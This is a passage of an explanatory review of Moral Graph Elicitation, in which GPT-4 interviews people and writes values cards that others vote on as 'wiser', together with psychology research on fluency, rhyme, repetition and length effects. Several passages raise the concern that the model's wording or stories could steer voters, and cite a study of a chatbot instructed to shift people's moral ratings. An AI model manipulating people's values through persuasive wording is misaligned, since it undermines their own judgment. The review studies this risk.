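# How wording, length, stories and AI authorship affect which moral value people judge wiser

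## How people are asked which of two values is wiser

Developers of AI chatbots have to decide how a chatbot should respond when people disagree about what a good response is, for instance when someone asks for advice about an abortion. Most developers train their models partly on comparisons in which paid workers pick the better of two responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Some also write a set of principles, a "constitution", and train the model to follow it. Since about 2023, a few researchers have tried to involve the general public. In one of their methods, participants see two moral values and say whether a person who moved from the first to the second became wiser.

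Participants read each value as a short text, usually written by a language model, so their answers could depend on the writing as well as on the value. This matters because the purpose of asking them is to find values that developers can train AI systems on.

The best-documented method of this kind is Moral Graph Elicitation. It produces a "moral graph", a network of values whose links record which value people judged wiser, and in which context. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed the method and tried it out on 500 Americans. All three researchers work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and OpenAI funded the project.

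Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend wants one that is open and allows some intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what the person cherishes. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where the person regards attending to them as part of living well. They call each item in the set an attentional policy.

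A values card presents the list under a title and a short summary. The card "Epistemic Humility" lists, among other things, doubts about a claim that come from the limits of one's methods, and the clarity that comes from separating facts from speculation. The word "honesty" alone would not distinguish this value from "Embodied Authenticity", a card for someone who also prizes honesty but attends to whether the words feel right in the body.

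### From an interview to a card

Participants first choose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework to behave, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its response. People tend to start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot may then ask what good thing the rule protects, ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. Once the chatbot has enough material, GPT-4 writes the card using a separate prompt, and the participant can ask for changes. In the case study, 97% of participants got a card.

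Wording enters the process when the interviewer paraphrases each answer, which gives participants phrases for their own views, and again when GPT-4 writes the card. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 post from the Meaning Alignment Institute that describes an earlier version of the method, cites as an advantage that the model's text makes it easier for people of different ideologies to accept the same card. That claim implies that wording changes how many people will embrace a value. The post also warns that the model could end up "leading the witness", and that better English speakers might get better cards.

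A transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published shows how much a card can differ from the views of the participant it came from. The participant first called abortion murder and said that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several rounds, GPT-4 offered a card named "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, provided the user was a Christian, then refused outright, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The participant's final reply was "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked the participant and ended the interview. The transcript contains no revised card, and the one that went forward was broader and milder than anything the participant had defended.

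Before showing participants their new card, the software looks for a close match among the cards already in the pool. It compares only the lists of attentional policies, using embeddings (numbers that represent a text's meaning), then uses another prompt to judge whether two cards would have people attend to the same things. If they would, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits, and the software drops the new one. Asked afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The older card now stands for both people, so everyone else will vote on wording that came from the earlier participant and GPT-4.

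In a talk with almost the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore a card's title and description, which he called "generated, not super important", and to look at the attentional policies. The matching software also uses only the policies, but voters see the whole card, with the title at the top.

### Stories, votes and rankings

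In the background, GPT-4 also groups values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it describes what both values are really about, what a person would have learned about the first, and how the attentional policies change. It then turns these notes into a transition story, a short first-person account of someone moving between the two values, such as a narrator who gives up discipline for curiosity. A language model also supplies the context, a phrase like "When advising someone in distress".

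Each participant saw the two cards alongside three stories, which the software chose for being close to the participant's own value. Participants were asked whether the person in each story had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, its October 2023 report on the same trial, instead lists four options: wiser, less wise, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure.

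The two accounts also differ on what it takes to create an edge (a link in the graph). In the 2024 paper, a majority has to agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The October 2023 report has a stricter rule, which rejects an edge if a substantial minority thinks it runs the opposite way or if the answers are spread too evenly over the options. Disagreement about direction eliminated two of the 71 candidate edges that had enough votes to consider.

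PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, then picks the winning values for each context. A card scores highly when people judge it wiser than many other cards, and each judgment counts for more when the card judged less wise also has a high score.

An advantage of PageRank is that a value can rank highly without many direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues tracked a card named "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion (it emerged from 22% of their 60 conversations). As votes came in, the card rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a plain count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method identifies expertise. However, PageRank would also spread any advantage that comes from wording. If a card gains links partly because it reads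 well, the resulting score also raises the score of any card chosen over it.

The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. Their votes produced a graph of 85 values, after merging, and 100 edges, with a single small cycle (a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before). Each participant judged three stories, so there were at most 1,500 votes, an average of no more than 15 per edge, and fewer if some votes went to pairs that never became edges. Eight votes out of 15 make a majority, so where opinion was close, even a small effect from the writing could change the result for an edge.

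### What "wiser" means

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, the person no longer needs to choose by B there. They wanted to collect these judgments rather than likes. A can replace B because it clarifies what was really important about B, an idea they take from Taylor, or because it balances B against other things that matter, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

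Someone can prefer one card to another because it is familiar, because it suits their politics, or for no reason at all. Judging it wiser means deciding that a person who moved to it from the other value would have grown wiser. In the parenting question, participants drew no edge between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Both are important, but a parent who went from one to the other would have made what Klingefjord and colleagues call a "shift in focus" rather than gained wisdom. The institute's October 2023 report makes the same point about the ballot, which asks people whether the person in the story grew wiser, not which value they like more.

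The question is a proxy, as the institute says, for whether the second value is more comprehensive than the first. It uses the everyday word "wiser" and appears next to a story that GPT-4 wrote to look like a gain of that kind. Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that this makes people more likely to mean "wiser" in the defined sense but does not guarantee it.

Another gap is that the definition concerns someone who has learned to choose by a value, while most voters have only read a card and a story about it. Klingefjord and colleagues found it encouraging that participants could assess moral reasoning without having been through it themselves. But such judgments depend on the text in a way that judgments from experience would not.

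### One text for each value

The votes are hard to interpret mainly because each value was presented in only one written version. "Informed Autonomy", for example, had one title, one summary and one list. If it beat another card, the value may have been wiser or the card may have been better written, and there is no way to tell which from the votes.

A little notation makes this plainer. Suppose that a card's pull on voters is the sum of two parts, *v* for the value and *t* for the text. When card 1 meets card 2, the vote depends on

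(*v*₁ + *t*₁) − (*v*₂ + *t*₂) + *s*,

where *s* is whatever the story adds. Since *v*₁ never appears without *t*₁, the votes can reveal the sum but not its parts. Extra voters do not help. Imagine a public that splits evenly between two values, and a smoother text that wins over ten people in every hundred. The count is 60 to 40, an edge appears, and with ten thousand voters it would look more secure than with a hundred. To pull *v* and *t* apart statistically, someone has to show the same value in more than one wording.

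Whenever two participants independently arrived at the same value, GPT-4 wrote it up twice. The researchers could have shown each version to different voters, the one comparison that would have directly tested whether the way a value is written up affects how wise people judge it. Instead, they merged the duplicates and discarded the second version. They had decent reasons to do this, since duplicates would have spread an already small number of votes over more cards, and they wanted to be able to say which group of people shared a value.

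This makes several of the encouraging results more ambiguous. Voters rarely disagreed about which of two values was wiser, perhaps because people largely agree on what is wise or because they responded alike to the same persuasive story. In another step, participants saw a mixed set of cards and picked those they thought wise for the question they had chosen. They picked cards written for the other two questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues read this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards sounded agreeable whatever the question.

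None of this shows that the writing swayed the votes. The cards' effect may have been modest, because one model wrote them all in one format, so they probably differed less in style than texts by 500 different people would have. The stories were not standardized in this way across the two sides, since each explained why one particular value was better.

### The claim that cards resist slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues want the graph to be robust, meaning hard for a well-resourced outsider to steer, and they argue that rhetoric should not easily get into it. They reason that people learn what to attend to under a value by living with it, so a rousing speech may get someone to repeat a slogan but will not easily supply the list of attentional policies. During the interview, people are also repeatedly asked what underlies their answers. The institute therefore judged in its October 2023 report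 that a slogan from a marketing campaign would be unlikely to make it into the graph. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the argument again in *Full-Stack Alignment*, contrasting structured cards with free text, which they consider open to capture by whoever controls the framing.

The argument is reasonable when applied to participants' slogans. In the transcript about abortion, the talk of murder did not make it into the card. But the interview replaces the participant's rhetoric with GPT-4's prose. The model drafts the list of policies, so the participant no longer has to produce it unaided, and a language model can write a plausible list for a value the participant has never lived by.

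To test the claim, the researchers used a prompt to score each participant's opening message from 1 to 5 for how ideological it was, then sorted the messages into three groups: not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological. They compared the groups' average answers to a survey question on whether the values participants had put forward and backed captured what mattered to them, and found no correlation. This addresses a real worry that committed partisans would feel the process had tried to convert them. But it doesn't show whether the writing affected votes, because every voter saw the same version of a card. The survey also measured how well represented people felt, which a flattering card might well increase.

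The paper describes its second piece of evidence in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value in the graph beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In the appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The main text's version is the weaker result, because people can accept a ranking as fair without agreeing with it. In both versions, people again saw the cards in their original wording.

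Klingefjord and colleagues list the problem among their limitations. The stories depend on GPT-4 and may carry its biases, and "more work is needed" to establish how much a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. The October 2023 report had already set a stronger requirement for any future in which a superintelligent AI proposes new values for people to check. The reasoning would have to be hard to counterfeit, so that the AI could not produce an argument that "sounds good" for any change of values whatsoever. Nobody has shown that the stories in the trial met that standard. One check would be to have GPT-4 write equally polished stories in the reverse direction and see whether people approved of those too.

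### Whether anyone has tested it since

No published experiment through 2026 appears to have changed the wording of a value's card or story while keeping the value itself the same, then counted the votes on which value is wiser. Edelman and colleagues restate the method and the 89% figure, and list among their open questions how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation. None of the posts that the Meaning Alignment Institute had listed by February 2026 announces such a test in its title. In 2023 the institute planned to build a larger graph with participants from around the world, and to train a model on it that people could try. A funding page on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, lists the risk that the graph might need to be bigger than expected, and Klingefjord's final report there gives no results. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, a page describing the same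 technique, assures readers that the interview double-checks against "finding a value that just sounds good", but this is not a measurement of the vote.

Experiments on related questions suggest that the concern is worth taking seriously. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older people judged two versions of the trolley problem and then read counterarguments from a language model. In the switch version, where one diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, 32.31% reversed their judgment. In the footbridge version, where one has to push a man to his death to stop the trolley, 36.92% did. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to shift people's ratings of how immoral something was, lowering ratings that began above the midpoint of the scale and raising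 those that began below it. Fifty-three people took part, and 47 provided follow-up data.

No one in either experiment was asked which of two values is wiser. Both experiments also gave people new arguments, possibly good ones, whereas a reworded card would give them nothing new to consider. A transition story is somewhere between the two, because it presents a reason for the change of values as a narrative.

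## Easy reading, polished phrases and repetition

Rewording a values card without changing its ideas can still change how easy it feels to read and understand. Psychologists call this felt ease *processing fluency*, and for several decades they have tested whether people mistake it for a merit of whatever they are reading about. Most of these experiments ask participants whether a statement is true, and a few ask how wrong an act is. Voters answer a different question about values cards, so applying the results to wisdom judgments requires an inference, which is safer for some findings than for others.

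### How ease turns into a judgment

In the proposed mechanism, a reader notices how easy a text is to process, finds ease mildly pleasant, and uses that feeling to answer whatever question is at hand. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, locates the error in the last step, because people readily notice the feeling but are poor at telling where it came from. A text can be hard to follow because its arguments are incoherent, but also because the reader is tired or the light is bad. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people who read instructions for an exercise routine in an awkward font expected the exercise itself to be harder.

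When people decide whether to believe a claim, they consider whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether its source is credible. They can check any of these slowly, by going through the details, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to process. Relying on this ease can be reasonable, because coherent and familiar claims are easier to process, so the quick check often gives the right answer. However, the fact that people use it doesn't show how often it is right.

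How easily people can see a text depends on things like its font, its contrast with the background and how long it stays on screen. How easily they understand it depends on how complex the message is, how well it fits its context and what they already know. Familiarity with the text, or with something related to it, helps with both. In the American trial, one model wrote all the values cards in the same format, so voters are unlikely to have found one card easier to see than another. But some cards could have been more familiar or easier to understand than others.

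Most of the cleanest experiments test legibility, because a researcher can change a font without changing the words. How far their results apply to wording depends on whether ease of seeing affects people in the same way as ease of understanding. Schwarz (2021) argues that the two need not be treated separately, because different sources of ease produce much the same feeling and therefore much the same effects.

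Experiments on reversing the effect count against this. Christian Unkelbach reported in 2007 that people trained to learn that easy statements tend to be false will start to judge them false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, repeated the training with two kinds of ease, repetition and colour contrast. Participants found the reversal harder to learn with repetition, and what they learned from colour contrast did not carry over to repeated statements. If the two kinds of ease felt identical, the lesson should have transferred. The effect of familiarity seems harder to reverse than the effect of clear print, and familiarity is also the kind of ease that can differ between cards.

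How people interpret ease also depends on the question they are answering. Schwarz points out that people asked whether they have seen something before will mistake clear presentation for a memory, while people asked how long it was on screen will mistake a memory for a longer showing. Each question brings to mind a rough theory of why something might feel easy. Nobody has established which theory "did this person become wiser?" brings to mind. Voters might take ease as a sign that a value is sound. Or, like the readers of the exercise instructions, they might feel that a value that is easy to read would be easy to live by, which could count against it if they think of wisdom as hard-won. People also sometimes take obscure wording as a sign of depth.

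Ease of reading has more influence when it changes from one item to the next, as it can for a voter comparing two cards side by side, than when each person sees only easy or only hard material. But people rely less on their feelings when they have other relevant information in mind and are motivated to use it. Participants in the trial had just been interviewed about what mattered to them, so they had more relevant information to draw on than most people in a psychology experiment.

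### Legible print and truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in easy-to-read blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, a later article on memory and belief, they accepted the hard-to-read statements about as often as they would have by guessing, and accepted the easy ones more often than that, whether or not they were true.

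The effect was small, a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, and it has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies of a refined version of the idea, which predicts the largest effect when a statement is suddenly easy to read after a run of hard ones. The studies varied the length of the runs, and in one condition the colours were calibrated first. Neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true people thought the statements were.

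Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so a failed manipulation does not explain this null result. They found the text easier to read but did not believe it more. Aktepe and Heck combined their data with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

If the effect of legibility is this fragile, organisers who set every values card in the same font are guarding against a bias that may barely exist, so the finding matters little in practice. It matters more for the theory, because legibility was the purest test of the claim that ease of reading alone makes a statement seem truer, with no change in wording and no earlier exposure.

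### Rhymes and mirrored sentences

Research on rhyme is closer to the problem of values cards, because the researchers changed the words and tried to keep the meaning. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) started with 50 rhyming aphorisms from dictionaries of proverbs, such as "Woes unite foes". They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing a rhyming word with a synonym: "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". They kept the 30 sets for which all 20 pilot participants said they could not recall the original and saw no difference in meaning between the versions.

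Sixty other undergraduates then read one version of each aphorism, ten that rhymed and twenty that didn't. They rated each from 1 to 9 for how easy it was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the two kinds of rewrite. When the researchers asked afterwards whether aphorisms that rhyme describe behaviour more accurately than those that don't, all 60 students said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

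That last result is a reason to doubt that asking voters will reveal wording effects. A few minutes after rating the rhymes as more accurate, the students sincerely denied believing that rhyme makes a statement more accurate.

The gap of one point on a nine-point scale is less reliable than its size suggests. When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh treated the aphorisms rather than the students as their sample, the difference was right at the edge of statistical significance, so a handful of the 30 sayings may have produced much of it. In *If It Talks Like the Truth* (The American Scholar), Jess Love calls the effect "about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable".

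Some of the swaps also changed more than the sound. "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", which is a different claim, and "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which is unidiomatic. The pilot group had accepted these as equivalent. Anyone rewriting a values card to test its wording would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the meaning could change in the title, the summary or any item on the list.

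In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) again had people judge the accuracy of unfamiliar aphorisms, either in their original form or in a modified form with the same meaning. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" was rated more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". This time they also cautioned some participants to distinguish an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning, which weakened the rhymes' advantage. According to a course blog from Colby College, the instruction told people to judge only the accuracy of the claim, and the rhyming aphorisms then got markedly lower ratings than in the group with no caution.

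The most natural interpretation is that people can partly separate form from content when reminded to, so a warning might be useful in ballot design. But participants may instead have guessed the experiment's purpose from the warning and rated the rhymes lower to show that they had not been fooled. Comparing the two groups' ratings cannot rule this out.

It is also unclear whether ease gives rhymes their advantage. In the 1999 experiment, the students rated the rhyming versions no more comprehensible (7.06) than the rewrites (6.83 and 7.11). McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people follow a rule of thumb that beautiful statements are true, which they named after Keats, who wrote that "beauty is truth, truth beauty". A year later they proposed that rhyme makes a statement easier to process and that people mistake this ease for conviction. Comprehensibility ratings may be too coarse to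 detect such ease, since a reader can understand two sentences equally well but read one faster.

Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, directly measured how fast people judged sentences. They studied antimetabole, a figure of speech that repeats words in reverse order, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." The plain version replaces "want" with "wish" in the first sentence and "get" with "receive" in the second, which removes the reversed repetition but keeps the meaning. In three of four studies, which had 797 participants in total, people rated the antimetaboles as more accurate than the plain versions. In the study that recorded response times, people took about a tenth less time to judge the antimetaboles, and this speed explained part of their higher accuracy ratings.

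The differences were tiny, however. In the study with the biggest gap, mirrored sentences averaged 6.28 and plain ones 6.08, a difference of less than a tenth of the standard deviation. In the study that found no reliable difference, the averages were 5.04 and 5.00.

These findings may apply only partly to values cards. Both lines of research used one-line sayings, which readers take in at a glance and have no good way to check, so the sound is much of what readers have to judge them by. A card gives voters a list of concrete things to attend to. Its title and summary are the parts most like an aphorism, and voters see them first, though Klingefjord told his audience to ignore them. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also deliberately left out aphorisms that express value judgments, because they thought people might hesitate to call these accurate or inaccurate. Their results therefore concern descriptions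 of how people behave, and extending them to claims about how people ought to live is conjecture.

### When the judgment is about right and wrong

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, tested whether fluency, or ease of reading, affects moral judgment. Participants read a series of moral violations, some in a clear font and some in a difficult one, so a violation was sometimes suddenly easier or harder to read than the ones before it. They rated the suddenly easy violations as less wrong than the suddenly hard ones.

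Laham and colleagues tested the effect of a departure from what the reader had got used to, and a clear font is a departure only after difficult ones. This differs from a rule that easy reading makes things seem good, under which a clear font would always lead people to judge violations somewhat more leniently. Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue more generally in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people draw on ease mainly when it changes from a baseline or differs from what they expected. Expecting ease can be enough, even without experiencing it. In one study they cite, people liked a brand more after an advertising slogan led them to expect that reasons for buying it would come easily.

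If wording affects voters in this relative way, it gives a card no fixed advantage. A plainly written card would have an advantage over a dense one but not over another plain one. The earlier notation for the vote, which assigned each card's text a single number, *t*, would then be a simplification, because the number would depend on the other card and perhaps on the cards the voter had just read.

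*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (Nadarevic and Kroneisen, 2020) did not replicate the finding in any of its five studies, which had 694 participants in total. Two studies varied the background behind the text, two varied the font and one varied the spaces between words. They used breaches of convention as well as moral violations. Participants' feelings about the scenario did strongly affect their ratings of wrongness. Nadarevic and Kroneisen conclude that their results cast "very strong doubt" on any effect of legibility on moral judgment.

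Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, reported the opposite effect, with people judging bad conduct less harshly when the text was harder to read. They described companies behaving well or badly, in either Arial or Brush Script, a less readable font that imitates handwriting. In the first study, with 470 people in Algeria and France, bad conduct scored 2.49 out of 7 for ethicality in Brush Script and 2.13 in Arial. In the second, with 503 online workers reading about a carmaker that broke environmental rules, the scores were 2.29 in Brush Script and 1.81 in Arial.

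Laham's result and this one fit different theories. If easy reading is pleasant, or makes an act seem familiar, a clearly printed offence should seem less bad. If difficult reading slows people down, they may get past their first angry reaction and consider reasons for the act, such as a polluting firm's need to protect jobs, so a badly printed offence should seem less bad. Grolleau and colleagues favour the second account. In their second study, people who read the difficult font reported deliberating somewhat more about the bad conduct, and this accounted for part of the difference, but the estimate only just excluded zero. Grolleau and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have challenged the original evidence that difficult fonts make people think more analytically.

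In their results, the font made no difference to ratings of good conduct, which matters more for values cards than the dispute over direction. Companies behaving well scored 5.36 in the difficult font and 5.45 in the clear one in the first study, and 5.98 and 6.10 in the second. These scores were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement, but a vote between two values is somewhat similar, because both cards describe something a decent person might care about. Nearly all the research on fluency and morality concerns offences, and what affects how harshly people condemn an offence may not affect which of two good values they admire more.

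### Repeated statements and repeated offences

The evidence is strongest for repetition. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that people rated repeated statements truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 of a standard deviation between the first and second encounter. Both effects are medium-sized and several times larger than any Reber and Schwarz found with colour.

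EBSCO's reference article *Illusory truth effect* reports that how true a claim seems rises most at the second encounter and only a little with each later one. Most studies used three or fewer repetitions, though some used as many as 27.

The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is that repeated statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Illusory implications*, a 2025 paper on how incidental exposure creates beliefs, contrasts this with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people at first believe any idea they entertain and must make an effort to disbelieve it afterwards. People may also have sensible reasons to trust a familiar saying. College students rate "Opposites attract" as more accurate than an unfamiliar paraphrase, and Love notes that they could be reasoning that a saying that has lasted so long probably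 has some truth to it.

The typical experiment repeats trivia word for word within a single session, so it offers little guidance on moral statements. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran seven experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,301 participants. People rated wrongdoings as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had read the descriptions before. The wrongdoings ranged from everyday lapses to sharing fake news and business misconduct. Repeated reading also reduced people's negative feelings, and weaker feelings went with milder judgments, so reduced emotion appears to be the cause. When Effron told participants to judge by reason rather than emotion, the effect disappeared.

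Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether this happens outside the laboratory. They texted people five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines included eight false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and the number of times each was sent varied between participants. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated those eight headlines and eight new ones on scales from 0 to 100. Counting this final survey, they had seen each repeated headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

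Participants rated repeated headlines as truer than new ones (an average of 51.12 against 47.33), but rated the acts they described as less unethical (79.40 against 80.85). The moral difference was reliable but small, about half as large as in comparable laboratory experiments. Only three of the 607 participants guessed that the study involved exposure and moral judgment.

The effect grew with repeated views, but each additional view added less. Pillai and colleagues estimated that each time the number of views doubled, people rated the act about half a point less unethical and the headline about one point truer. Someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate the act about two points less unethical than someone seeing it for the first time. An earlier experiment by Effron found a drop between the first and second viewings but none between the second and sixth, as one would expect if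 the later changes were too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

Repeating a headline can make it more believable while making the deed it describes seem less bad. Pillai and colleagues considered whether belief might work against this leniency, since people should be angrier about something that really happened, but found no sign that it did. The leniency was linked mainly to anger. People felt less of it about the repeated headlines, and those who felt less judged the deeds less harshly. There was a weaker link with how unusual the act seemed. Both links are statistical associations rather than demonstrated causes, but they suggest that repetition has several effects at once. The supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, a later set of experiments on transgressions that go viral, includes another possibility, that people infer from repeated encounters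 that an act is infamous, which would presumably make them harsher.

### Cards that a voter meets more than once

Some values cards will reach more voters than others, but this alone does not make them familiar, because a card that 300 people see once each is new to all of them. For repetition to matter, the same voter has to see the same card, or its phrases, more than once. Organisers who want to know whether exposure was equal would therefore need to count viewings per voter as well as per card.

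In Moral Graph Elicitation, a participant could see the same value card repeatedly within a single session. A card that wins often is likely to have many neighbours, and a participant's three transition stories, all close to their own value, could lead from three different values to the same popular one. The participant would then read that card three times, each time compared with a different value. The second viewing adds the most to judged truth, so even three viewings could have an effect.

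Evidence that repeated claims seem truer suggests that a familiar card would gain support. Evidence that repetition makes an act seem more common suggests the same, if people take what is common to be right. But if repetition dulls anger at a wrong, it might also dull the admiration that a moving description of a value produces. A card that touched voters at first reading would then lose some of its appeal by the third. Of the routes Pillai and colleagues measured, the one through feeling had the largest effect, but they measured it for anger at companies, and whether admiration fades in the same way is a guess.

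The two predictions also differ in which cards repetition would help. A general gain from familiarity would help every repeated card. Fading emotion would hurt stirring cards and help any that a voter had at first found slightly offensive, such as a card on religious duty shown to a secular voter. The two effects could cancel out in the average over all cards, even if repetition were changing individual results.

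Effron's instruction to use reason is some evidence that the emotional part would be weak here. On the ballot, people read an account of what someone learned and judge whether that person grew wiser, which encourages reasoning more than a headline does. But the account is a first-person story, and people don't read stories the way they check arguments.

Familiarity also comes from outside the ballot. A voter who grew up hearing a phrase in church, in therapy or at a union meeting will find a card that uses it easier to read than its rival, however often the software has shown either one. Organisers can even out the order of the stories but not this familiarity, because the same phrase is familiar to some voters and new to others. Its effect would also be hard to detect, since those who know the phrase may instead prefer the card because they have lived by the value and know its worth.

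Participants are most familiar with their own card, which they have just helped to write, or with the older card that replaced it. If familiarity dominated wisdom judgments, they should prefer that card. The trial provides a little evidence that they do not, at least on the stronger of the two published versions of its 89% figure, in which participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These participants could see that others had judged the winner wiser, but the figure would still suggest a limit to the effect of familiarity, since it did not outweigh other people's opinions.

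## Length, detail and vagueness

Calling one values card "more detailed" than another could mean that it has more words, lists more things to attend to, or describes them more concretely. These features often go together, but a writer can change each one separately.

The table shows versions of an invented value for someone listening to a friend in distress. Each version has two attentional policies, with a key word in capitals as on a real card.

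| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Short (10 words) | OPENNESS to the other person. RESPECT for what they need. | PAUSES before they say more. REQUESTS for advice, not comfort. |
| Long (30 words) | A deep and genuine OPENNESS to everything that the other person brings to the conversation. A sincere and lasting RESPECT for whatever it is that the person may truly need. | PAUSES in which they have stopped talking but are about to say something more. REQUESTS in which they ask for advice on what to do, rather than for someone's comfort. |

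Going down a column triples the number of words without adding anything for the reader to attend to. Going across a row makes the policies more concrete at the same length. The number of policies can also vary at a fixed length. For example, "PAUSES mid-story. REQUESTS for advice. SIGNS that they are tired" fits three policies into ten words.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person attends to, so lengthening a card changes the value only if the added text includes a new policy for what to attend to. It is harder to tell whether making a card more specific changes its value. For example, a person told to respect what a friend needs might listen for requests for advice, or might offer to cook dinner. Voters who prefer a more specific version may like its wording, or they may like a value that the vague version didn't specify.

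Two cards from the American trial show how easily the features get confused. Participants agreed that, where motivation is the issue, "Igniting Curiosity" is wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". The losing card lists four policies in 25 words, and the winning card lists three in 24. But the winning card is longer overall because its summary has 18 words, against 6 on the losing card. It also has the most concrete policy on either card, about moments when the user's eyes light up. Adjusting the votes statistically for word count would deal with only one of these differences.

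### Longer explanations

The best evidence on length comes from research on how much people trust AI answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 179 Americans a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

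People were most confident in answers that came with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with none. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% is small enough to be chance.

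Although Steyvers and colleagues describe this as an effect of length, the longer explanations also contained more reasons. The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible for the short explanations, and removed the reasons altogether for the briefest. The experiment had no padded explanations like the one in the bottom row of the table, so it can't separate the effect of more words from the effect of more reasons. The safest reading is that people find an answer more believable when more material supports it, even if the material doesn't help them judge.

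The participants also had little else to judge the answers by. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most people know more about raising children or comforting a friend than about university physics, so extra text should influence them less when they vote on values.

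### Concrete wording

In a 2010 experiment at the University of Basel, Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke tested whether concrete wording makes statements seem truer when length stays the same. Forty-six people rated 52 obscure trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Each statement had a concrete version, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", and an abstract one, such as "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens" (both are false). They reasoned that a verb like "wrote", unlike "is by", calls up an image that seems easy to verify. People judged the concrete versions truer, with a medium-sized standardised difference of 0.48.

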